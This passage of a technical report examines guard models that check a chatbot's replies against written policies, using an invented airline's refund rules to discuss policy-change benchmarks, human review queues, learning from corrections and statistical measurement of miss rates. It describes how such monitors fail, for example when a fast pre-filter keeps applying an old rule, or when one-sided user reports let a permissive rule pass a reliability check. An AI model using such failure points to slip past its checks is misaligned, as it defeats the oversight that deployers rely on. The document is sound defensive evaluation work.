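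The 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 score rose from 72.9% to 76.9% during this stage. When the researchers left out the pair loss, the score fell to 59.2%, so evidently the model had to learn from the comparison between opposing examples, and the examples alone were not enough. The paired score rose from 57.5% to 70.4% on unfamiliar policies but fell from 83.1% to 73.8% on familiar ones.

SingGuard's developers created opposing examples by editing rules. They widened a rule's scope, added an exemption or changed the evidence it required, then relabelled the same content under the edited rule. SingGuard was 74.2% accurate on cases with changed rules, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. SingGuard's training also drew on about three million examples of many kinds, including over a million with written reasoning, so this comparison can't show how much the edited rules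 contributed.

The airline could build such pairs by presenting the same refund promise under its February and March policies. It should use different replies for training and testing, and preferably different policy revisions too. Otherwise, the discriminator could pass by memorising this one change.

### Checking one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also ran SafePyramid with one rule per query and combined the answers afterwards. The table gives average matching rates.

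| Model | Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | One rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 17.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 6.5% |

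The gain is large for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whose exact-match rate also rose from 13.6% to 32.3%. GPT-5.5's average hardly changed, but the model did better at level 1 and worse at level 0. Splitting the policy therefore seems most useful for smaller models and for rules that depend on one another.

Part of the gain comes from the benchmark supplying each rule with the relevant policy context already organised, so the model didn't have to search the policy for it. The airline would have to link each rule to its context itself when it writes separable rules. It would also need one query per rule, or about 33 instead of one for a level 2 policy.

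DynaGuard-8B's matching rate of 6.5% is far below its F1 score of 73.1% on the custom policies in its own paper, but the two figures measure different things. F1 measures how well it detects that a conversation broke some rule, whereas the matching rate requires a nearly complete list. DynaGuard-8B's disagreement rate at level 0 implies that it judged at most 84% of individual rules correctly. At that rate, it would get all 16 rules right only about 6% of the time. Still, 84% per rule is well below GPT-5.5's roughly 96%, even though DynaGuard had the easier version of the task.

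### More reasoning

On SafePyramid, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly with the harder policies. Moving from its low to its highest reasoning setting raised the average matching rate by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2, but changed it little at level 0. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model work through a task in steps, raised its average from 55.2% to 60.4% on a sample of 900 cases.

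Reasoning also made general models more responsive to changed policies, but much slower. On PolicyShiftBench, it raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6% to 29.8% but increased the time per verdict from about 0.1 seconds to 13, a delay that a customer waiting for a chat reply would notice.

LPG is designed to keep the benefit of written reasoning without the delay. The model computes ten intermediate steps as lists of numbers rather than words, then states its verdict and names the rules violated. It is trained so that these steps match the internal states of a model that reasons in words. Accuracy on the altered benchmark was 72.2% with the ten steps and 68.1% without them. Each verdict took about 0.9 seconds, while Qwen3-4B took 7 seconds to reason in full.

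Training a discriminator to write out its reasoning can make it perform worse. When Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard to do this, its average F1 score was 64.6%, 12 points lower than when they trained it to give only a short verdict. SingGuard's developers noticed a possible cause in their own model. It gives a provisional verdict before it reasons, so it could use its reasoning to justify that verdict instead of checking it. During reinforcement learning, they therefore excluded the first word of the answer from the update and rewarded only the final verdict.

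SingGuard can also save time by stopping after the provisional verdict if its confidence is high enough. This is risky just after a policy change, because a discriminator that has learned the old rule may misjudge the changed cases with high confidence. It would then stop before comparing them with the new policy. The airline should test the changed cases in the mode it uses in practice, and require full reasoning on refund questions if the quick mode fails.

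### Adjustable categories and thresholds

Some products let customers change the check without writing rules. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a system in which each request can specify the categories of unsafe content to look for and how sensitive the check should be. The model's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the system turns the model's raw scores for these two words, z, into a probability:

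p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

It flags the content if this probability is at least the threshold τ. A bank could switch on the data-leak category, and a creative-writing site could switch off the political-content category, without retraining. The paper lists thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as low, medium and high. A higher threshold makes the check less sensitive, so 0.3 is the most sensitive of the three.

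These controls suit a company that wants to add or drop an entire category, or that has changed its mind about how bad misses are relative to false alarms. They can't move a boundary within a category. For example, the airline's discriminator might give a probability of 0.95 both to a refund promise made 36 hours after purchase and to one made 60 hours after. The new policy allows only the first, but no threshold can let it through and still block the second.

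Wang and Li report results only on benchmarks with fixed labels. Their scores are high, with an average F1 of 87.1% on English prompts, but they don't change a policy and check whether the verdicts change accordingly.

### When a trained classifier is still better

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on the strict multi-policy test described earlier. The 120-billion-parameter model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI trained it, so training a model to read policies helped. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The report doesn't state how many policies each case included, so these figures are hard to compare with SafePyramid's. It also gives no results for the same text before and after the policy is edited.

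OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than a discriminator that reads the rule. At one minute per label, 20,000 labels would take one person about two months of full-time work. The airline could use a rule-reading discriminator from 1 March while people correct the labels that the revision affects, then return to a retrained classifier if it does better on both changed and unchanged cases.

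OpenAI combines the two designs to save computation, using small, fast classifiers to choose which content the Safety Reasoner examines. If the airline did the same, its fast classifier could also keep applying the old rule. If a new policy forbids a phrase that this classifier treats as harmless, replies containing the phrase will never reach the discriminator that reads the new policy. The test therefore has to run the changed cases through the entire system, starting with the fast classifier.

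## Reviewing flagged outputs and learning from corrections

The invented airline's discriminator flags about 474 replies a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take nearly 16 hours, or two people's full-time work. The airline has to decide which replies are worth a person's time and find out whether that person's verdicts are better than the discriminator's. It also needs a safe way to use corrections to improve later verdicts.

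### Pass, review or block

The airline can send a reply, hold it for a reviewer or block it. Suppose that a missed violation costs $50 and a review costs $1, as before, and that blocking an acceptable reply costs $5 because the customer then phones. If a reply has probability p of breaking the rule and reviewers never make mistakes, the expected costs in dollars are

send: 50p

review: 1

block: 5(1 − p)

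Sending is cheapest when p is below 2% and blocking is cheapest when p is above 80%, so people should review the replies in between. In general, review is worthwhile when p is between C_review / C_miss and 1 − C_review / C_block. The scores have to be calibrated for these thresholds to work.

Reviewers' mistakes narrow the range in which review is the cheapest option. If a reviewer releases 10% of the violations and blocks 3% of the acceptable replies, the expected cost of a review becomes 1 + 5p + 0.15(1 − p), and review is cheapest only when p is between about 2.5% and 39%. Above 39%, the risk that the reviewer releases a $50 mistake outweighs the $5 cost of blocking a good reply.

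With such a reviewer, sending every flagged output to a person costs only slightly less than blocking them all. Blocking all 474 costs $2,470 a day, including the cost of the 20 violations that the discriminator misses. Reviewing them all still costs about $2,418, because the reviewer releases 18 of the 180 flagged violations, which raises the number reaching customers from 20 to 38. The airline would save more by blocking the highest-scoring outputs and reviewing the rest.

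Flags also arrive unevenly. One reviewer can handle the average hour's flags, about 20, in 40 minutes. If a storm cancels flights and the rate rises to 60 an hour, the queue grows by 30 replies every hour. The airline needs to decide in advance what happens to replies that wait too long. Releasing them unchecked would be the worst choice, since customers ask most about refunds during a storm.

### Setting the release rule from expert verdicts

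Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use experts' judgements, rather than assumed costs, to set the release threshold. In their setting, a generator writes an answer, a verifier scores it, and the generator may revise it over several rounds. A release rule consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If no answer reaches the minimum score within those rounds, the task goes to an expert.

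A stricter score threshold provably never increases the share of tasks the system handles alone, but it doesn't necessarily lower the error rate among released answers. It can change which draft the system releases, and the later draft may be worse. The scores alone therefore aren't enough to establish that a rule is safe.

To find out, they run the system on pilot tasks, each with a randomly chosen threshold, and have an expert judge every answer it would release. If a rule released R answers and B were wrong, they calculate how likely B or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit α:

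p-value = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

A small p-value is evidence that the true error rate is below the limit. The method adjusts for testing many rules at once, then selects the approved rule that automates the most work. Approving a single rule with a 5% error limit at 95% confidence would take 59 released answers with no errors, or 93 with one error.

On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks automated rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as expert judgements accumulated, leaving about three-quarters of the work to experts. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler methods that required consistently high scores before automating either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

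The guarantee holds only while the generator, the verifier and the experts' standard stay the same. When the airline's free-cancellation period changes on 1 March, some of the old verdicts become wrong, so the airline would need new expert judgements before relying on the same threshold.

### Replies that never reach the queue

Violations that the discriminator misses never enter the review queue, so people also have to read a random sample of the replies that passed. Someone who reads 100 of these a day will find a violation roughly every five days.

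Without this sample, the airline would adjust the discriminator using only corrections from the queue. Each of those marks a flagged reply as acceptable, so the discriminator would only learn to flag less.

Mixing the sample of 100 passed replies into the queue without labels also keeps reviewers from knowing for certain that the discriminator flagged the reply they are reading, as they would if the queue held only flagged replies. This raises the daily load to about 19 hours.

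### Do people improve the verdict?

The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

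That second comparison matters more to the airline, which already has a discriminator and wants to know whether adding a person helps. The loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a loss of 0.23. Reviewing a reply is a decision task, and according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses in that earlier work came in decision tasks, while people and AI gained from working together on creating content.

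These are averages over very different experiments. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, though an auditing model from another company checked another 30 and found no wrong numbers. The results are a good reason to test a review process before trusting it, but we can't use them to predict how well a particular process will work.

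*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 results, people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 where people were more accurate, and fell short of it by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. By this standard, human review should help with the airline's queue, because only 38% of flags are correct, while the fallible reviewer described above would judge about 94% of the flagged replies correctly. A person rechecking the whole day's output would add much less.

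### Sending people the uncertain cases

Two experiments tested this kind of division directly, with different results. In both, the AI's answer stood when its confidence was high, and people decided the remaining cases.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

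Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on harder material, including science questions, long documents and conversations that might contain deception. The small model GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the 952 test items right, people got 49.9%, and the best way of dividing the items between them got 69.3%. The gain over the model alone is about four items and could easily be chance.

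People couldn't help much because they did worse than the model even where it was unsure. On 122 low-confidence items, they scored 28.4% and the model scored 37.7%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of all items, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were members of the public, so experts might have done better.

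A review queue works only if the discriminator's score picks out cases that people judge better than the discriminator does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) isolates the effect of the score by giving people advice from AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measures this separation by AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Each 0.1 increase in AUC raised the advantage of the person and AI together over the better of the two alone by about 2 percentage points.

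The airline can check both conditions with its own data by comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the discriminator's on labelled replies from each score band. There is no reason to ask the reviewer about replies in a band where the reviewer isn't more accurate.

### Relying on the machine's verdict

The information reviewers see affects how well they judge. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of AI help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. One form showed people the search results and selected quotations but no verdict. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no detectable harm where the AI was wrong (64.0% with help, compared with 61.5% without).

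Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so the fuller help produced no significant overall gain. When raters saw only quotations, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many raters had done the task before, and a later group reached 90.3% in the same system without help.

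That later group also showed that useful help can become harmful. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a difference, and seeing the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences. The airline should therefore retest its review screen as its staff gain experience.

In Xu and colleagues' study, people who saw the model's two most likely answers improved by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 when it was wrong. They mostly adopted good suggestions and rarely caught bad ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found much the same in a question-answering game. Teams of people and AI got 81.7% right, while people alone got slightly over a third and a randomly chosen AI a little over half. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI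 suggestions. People can evidently be good at choosing between machine answers, but a reviewer at the airline has the harder task of rejecting a single verdict.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which seems to contradict Jain and colleagues. The results may differ because the studies looked at different kinds of cases. Explanations help when the AI is usually right, but a review queue concentrates the cases where it is often wrong.

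People can also give AI predictions too little weight. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that participants did this mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 people to assess eight claims in each of several information settings. The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it could classify with high confidence and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction on the cases left to them added almost nothing. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues similarly concluded from work with radiologists that a case should usually go to a person or to the AI, and rarely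 to a person assisted by the AI.

For the airline, this suggests showing the reviewer the conversation, the booking and the relevant fare rule, but not the discriminator's score or explanation. The reviewer needs the booking to decide whether to release the reply, whereas a labeller decides only whether the reply makes a promise.

### Effort and fatigue

The participants in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) discusses an earlier experiment in which 181 recruiters each judged 44 job applications. Collins questions a popular account's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless.

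Neither finding is about fatigue over a working day. Jain and colleagues' raters worked for one to three hours, and the analysis used only each rater's first 28 or 42 ratings, whereas a reviewer who takes half of the airline's queue reads about 237 flagged replies a day. The airline can measure fatigue by planting replies with known verdicts throughout the shift and comparing accuracy in the first and last hours. If accuracy falls, the cost of a review rises, and people should see a narrower range of scores.

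### Four routes for a correction

Suppose a reviewer reading the random sample finds that the discriminator passed a refund promise, "We'll make this right on your card". The airline can use this correction in four ways.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Main risk | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Minutes | Every reply | More false alarms, and the original mistake may remain | Count misses, false alarms and review hours on labelled replies |
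| Edit the rule | Minutes, plus approval | Every reply the new wording covers | Verdicts change on cases nobody considered, or the discriminator ignores the edit | Run the old and new policies on the same replies and explain each changed verdict |
| Store the case | Minutes | Replies that resemble it | A wrong correction repeats itself, or the case misleads on a similar reply | Try near-identical replies whose correct verdict is the opposite |
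| Retrain | Days or weeks | Possibly every reply | Old mistakes return and scores shift | Rerun all past corrections and recalibrate the threshold |

Lowering the threshold helps only if the reply's score was just below the old threshold. If the discriminator gave this reply a 0.1% chance of being a violation, moving the threshold from 2% to 1% would still let it through. If the change also doubled the false-alarm rate to 6%, reviewers would have to read another 294 acceptable replies a day, which would take almost 10 hours. Changing the threshold makes sense when the cost of errors changes, such as when a court decision makes each miss more expensive.

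Editing the rule is better when the correction reveals a general gap. The policy's owner could add the sentence to the borderline examples, and a discriminator that reads the rule would receive the edit with the next reply. The airline still has to test that the discriminator follows it.

Storing the case means keeping the reply with its correct verdict and adding both to the discriminator's prompt whenever a similar reply arrives. This is quick and affects few other verdicts, so it suits an isolated mistake. But a similar reply may need a different verdict. For example, "We'll make this right on your next flight" shares most of its words with the stored case but offers no refund.

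Retraining is worthwhile once the airline has hundreds of corrections that no simple rule would cover. Its effects are the hardest to predict, because adjusting the weights to fix the scores of one type of reply can change the score of any other.

Whichever method it uses, the airline should run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on the same cases to find out what else changed. The cases should include the corrected reply, several new paraphrases of it, earlier corrections and a random sample of ordinary replies. The paraphrases are needed because a system that has only memorised the corrected reply will still judge that exact wording correctly.

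The ordinary replies don't need labels in advance, because the airline runs both versions on them and has people read only the replies whose verdict changed. The sample has to be fairly large, though. A change that wrongly flags another 0.5% of acceptable replies would affect 49 customers a day, but a test on 200 acceptable replies would miss it 37% of the time. A test on 600 would miss it 5% of the time.

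### How LiSA learns from reported errors

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) combines stored cases with automatically written rules. It is a memory attached to a guard model, which decides whether to allow or refuse an action. LiSA runs in a daily cycle, and the guard itself is never retrained.

1. The guard judges the day's cases, and users report its mistakes with the verdict they consider correct.
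2. After the day ends, a stronger model turns the reports into at most three broad rules. One example says that people in confidential roles may share general or public information. Each rule recommends either allowing or refusing.
3. Software merges rules with similar meanings and adds up the evidence for and against them.
4. Software also groups similar reported cases. Where a group contains both verdicts, it writes narrower rules that describe what separates them. In one group, telling others that a friend attended a lecture was acceptable if it was a public talk but not if a fringe group held it.
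5. When a new case arrives, LiSA retrieves up to two broad rules and two narrow ones. It shows the guard a broad rule only if a lower bound on the rule's reliability is high enough. Narrow rules always go through, with their counts of supporting and conflicting cases. If no rule remains, the guard decides as it would without LiSA.

The lower bound prevents a rule with little evidence from influencing many verdicts. A rule confirmed once and never contradicted has a perfect record, but so might an unreliable rule after one case. LiSA starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s confirmations and c contradictions, the plausible values follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and LiSA takes a low quantile of it. With no contradictions, the formula is simple:

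lower bound = q^(1/(s + 1))

Here q is the chosen quantile, the probability that the true reliability lies below the bound.

| Confirmations, no contradictions | Bound with q = 10% | Bound with q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

LiSA uses the 5% quantile and requires a bound of at least 0.55, so a rule needs five confirmations before it reaches the guard. One contradiction raises the requirement to about seven confirmations, and five contradictions raise it to about 15.

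The way LiSA counts its first confirmations weakens this protection. Each day's reports form one batch, and a new rule gets one confirmation for every report in the batch with the same verdict, even if the rule is unrelated to that report. If six users report on the same day that the guard should have refused, all for unrelated reasons, each refusal rule written that evening starts with six confirmations and passes immediately.

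### LiSA's results

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to AI agents. After each day, they tested the system on separate cases. The table gives final F1 scores averaged over the benchmarks, with the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard. For the last column, they reversed 20% of the reported verdicts at random.

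| Method | What it remembers | Clean reports | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | A safety checklist | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Individual corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Broad and narrow rules, with the reliability check | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Broad rules did better than stored cases when the reports were accurate and slightly worse when many were wrong. The reversal fits the fact that a mistaken rule affects everything it covers, rather than only the outputs similar to one stored case. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Synapse and ReasoningBank, because both were designed for longer tasks and Kim and colleagues had to adapt them.

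LiSA's reliability check mattered mainly when some verdicts were wrong. With clean reports, removing the check lowered LiSA's score only from 0.962 to 0.959, while removing the narrow rules lowered it to 0.931. With 20% of verdicts reversed, LiSA scored 0.854 without the check, so the check accounted for almost all of LiSA's advantage over the older methods. Replacing the lower bound with a rule's simple success rate gave 0.883.

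The model that writes the rules also has to be good. When Flash-Lite also wrote the rules, the score with clean reports fell to 0.915, below ReasoningBank's. Customers don't have to wait while rules are written, so the airline could use a larger model for that step.

### Who reports a mistake

LiSA received a report of every error the guard made in the simulation. Real users notice only some errors, and they have reasons to report some and keep quiet about others. For example, a customer will probably complain if an airline's assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but has no reason to complain if it promises something the fare rules forbid.

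The reliability check can't correct for this, because it treats the reports as a fair sample. Suppose 29 customers a day complain about blocked replies and nobody reports the 20 improper promises. A rule that recommends allowing such replies could collect 29 confirmations and no contradictions, giving it a lower bound of 0.90, even if it also lets through most of the improper promises.

The simulated noise was also unusual. Only real errors produced reports, and there were only two possible verdicts, so a reversed report marked the guard's wrong verdict as correct. Few users would file such a report. They are more likely to complain about a correct refusal they didn't like, which never happened in the simulation.

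LiSA allows a stricter bound for rules that permit something than for rules that refuse it, though Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this controls the balance of errors. The airline could use the stricter setting and have the policy's owner approve every permissive rule. It should also feed in violations found in the random sample of passed replies, since finding them doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The refunds team can supply more, because customers eventually try to claim what the assistant promised them, as Jake Moffatt did. Each claim that the fare rules don't support may point to a reply the discriminator missed.

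LiSA's experiments never changed the correct verdicts, so they don't show how it would handle a revised policy. Old evidence could slow its response. A rule with 30 confirmations under the February policy would need about 15 contradictions after 1 March before its bound fell below 0.55, and customers who benefit from an outdated rule wouldn't supply them. The airline should therefore store the policy version with every remembered case and rule. When the policy changes, it should suspend the affected ones until someone checks them against the new wording.

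## Measuring how reliable the checks are

On an average day, the invented airline's discriminator correctly classifies 9,686 of 10,000 replies, an accuracy of 96.9%. A discriminator that never flagged anything would be right on 98%, because only 200 of the replies are violations. Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, so the airline needs separate figures for the violations the discriminator misses, the good replies it stops and the share of its flags that are correct.

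### Precision and the base rate

With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate v,

precision = rv / (rv + f(1 − v))

The table applies this to 10,000 replies, with the airline's recall of 90% and false-alarm rate of 3% in every row.

| Base rate | Violations flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 150 | 96.8% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 270 | 76.9% |
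| 2% | 180 | 20 | 294 | 38.0% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 2 | 299 | 5.7% |

Many test sets resemble the first row because their builders include as many violations as acceptable cases. A supplier could truthfully report 97% precision from such a test, but the airline would get 38%.

The last row shows what could happen if a better generator cut violations to 20 a day. Only about one flag in 18 would be correct, and reviewers might conclude that the discriminator had got worse. The airline would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.3% to bring precision back to 38%. A policy revision can also change the base rate. The extension on 1 March lowers it because it permits some promises that the old policy forbade.

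### How many violations a claim needs

Suppose the discriminator catches all 300 known violations in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would still have a 4.9% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰). The test therefore supports the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, but no stronger claim. In general, when there are no misses in n cases,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

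One miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

To find 300 violations at a base rate of 2%, people would have to read about 15,000 random replies, which would take 250 hours at one minute each. The review queue can't replace this random sample, because the only violations in it are those the discriminator has already caught. Testers can provoke violations, but the bound then covers only the kinds they tried, and Anthropic's public demonstration showed that other people may find new kinds.

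The bound also assumes that the 300 cases are independent. If the airline writes 10 versions of each of 30 templates, a discriminator that catches one version will probably catch the other nine. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same template. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 55, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 5%. With ρ = 1, they are worth 30 and the bound is 9.5%. A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count templates. The same applies to several violations from one conversation, which often repeat the same wording.

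Ignoring the dependence between judges' votes on the same pair can change a study's conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language-model judges choose between pairs of responses, then drew many samples of 100 pairs. On one category of questions, 79% of the samples gave a statistically significant result when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent, but only 52% did when each pair was counted once. The difference was much smaller on mathematics, where at most 2% of samples were significant only when the votes were counted as independent.

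### When the reference labels are wrong

Every figure so far depends on the reference labels being correct. The table shows what the airline would measure if some were wrong, based on one day's replies and a true recall of 90%.

| Invented errors in the labels | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 98 acceptable replies marked as violations, at random | 61% |
| 98 acceptable replies marked as violations, all among the discriminator's own false alarms | 93% |
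| 20 violations marked as acceptable, at random | 90% |
| 20 violations marked as acceptable, the same 20 that the discriminator misses | 100% |

The 98 replies are only 1% of the acceptable ones, but they are counted as violations alongside the 200 real ones. If the errors are random, the discriminator flags about three of the 98. It also flags 180 of the real violations, so it appears to catch 183 violations out of 298.

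Measured recall is too high when the discriminator and the labellers make the same mistakes. This can happen if the labellers see the discriminator's verdicts, or if a similar language model writes the labels. Rechecking only the cases where the label and the verdict differ won't reveal these shared mistakes, so a second person should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

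### Correcting the flagged share

The earlier correction for model-written labels also works for traffic that nobody has labelled. Written with specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, it is

true share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the airline the denominator is 0.87, and the flag rate of 4.74% again becomes 2%.

In practice, the error rates are themselves estimates from a human-labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Its main ingredient is

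variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flag rate among n unlabelled replies, and θ is the corrected share of violations. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ acceptable replies, and the recall q₁ from m₁ violations. Suppose the airline measures its error rates on 1,000 acceptable replies and 100 violations, then applies the correction to one day's traffic. The 95% interval for θ runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, 1 − q₀, accounts for about 85% of the variance.

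But the airline may do better without the correction. If people labelled 1,100 random replies and found 22 violations, the interval would be 1.3% to 3.0%. The weighted sample described earlier, with 1,427 labels, would give about 1.8% to 2.5%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction improves most on human labels alone when the judge is accurate and the true share is near one half. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

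The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. Its intervals contained the true win rate in at least 95% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

It also still works when the base rate changes, provided that recall and specificity stay the same. Some alternatives, such as prediction-powered inference, don't. That method takes the judge's average verdict and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled cases. If violations are more common in the labelled sample than in current traffic, that difference is wrong for current traffic.

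A judge's recall and specificity can differ from one model's answers to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge, the estimate corrected with reused error rates had Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

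The cause was the denominator, recall + specificity − 1. For this judge it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so dividing by it magnified any error in Gemma's numerator more than tenfold. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model at least got the direction right, putting Gemma 15 points ahead. The airline's denominator of 0.87 is much safer, but if the airline replaces its generator, it should measure the discriminator's error rates again on the new generator's replies before comparing violation rates.

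### Calibration and conformal risk control

The airline can check whether its discriminator's scores are calibrated by grouping labelled replies by score and counting the violations in each group. This is hardest near the low threshold that the airline's costs imply, where a group of 1,000 replies with 20 violations is consistent with a true violation rate from 1.3% to 3.1%.

Conformal risk control sets a threshold that limits the miss rate even if the scores aren't calibrated. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to medical summaries, states the theorem, due to Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let λ be a setting that makes the check stricter as it rises, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i, which lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with λ. Given n labelled cases and a limit α, choose the smallest λ for which

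(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case as a complete loss.

For the airline, each case is a known violation, and the loss is 1 if the discriminator misses it. With 99 violations and a limit of 10%, the discriminator may miss at most nine, because (9 + 1)/100 = 10%. The airline therefore sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The guarantee holds if the next violation is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The next violation's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the discriminator misses it only if it ranks among the lowest ten.

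*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from one particular sample can produce a miss rate above the limit. With 99 violations and a 10% limit, the true miss rate would typically fall between 5% and 17%. To be 95% confident that its own threshold keeps the miss rate below 10%, the airline would have to use the fifth-lowest score.

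A discriminator can also meet an overall limit while handling one type of violation badly. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on tool calls by AI agents, shows that with an overall limit of α, the risk for a group that makes up a share p of the cases can be as high as α/p. If a tenth of the airline's violations concerned vouchers, the discriminator could miss all of them and still meet a 10% overall limit.

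### What a rule change breaks

After a rule change, new violations are no longer exchangeable with old ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives a bound for a threshold that nobody updates:

new risk ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance between the old cases P and the new cases Q. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the airline bans a phrase it used to allow, and 20% of violations now contain that phrase. If the other 80% have the same distribution as the old violations, the distance is 0.2, and the guaranteed limit rises from 10% to 30%.

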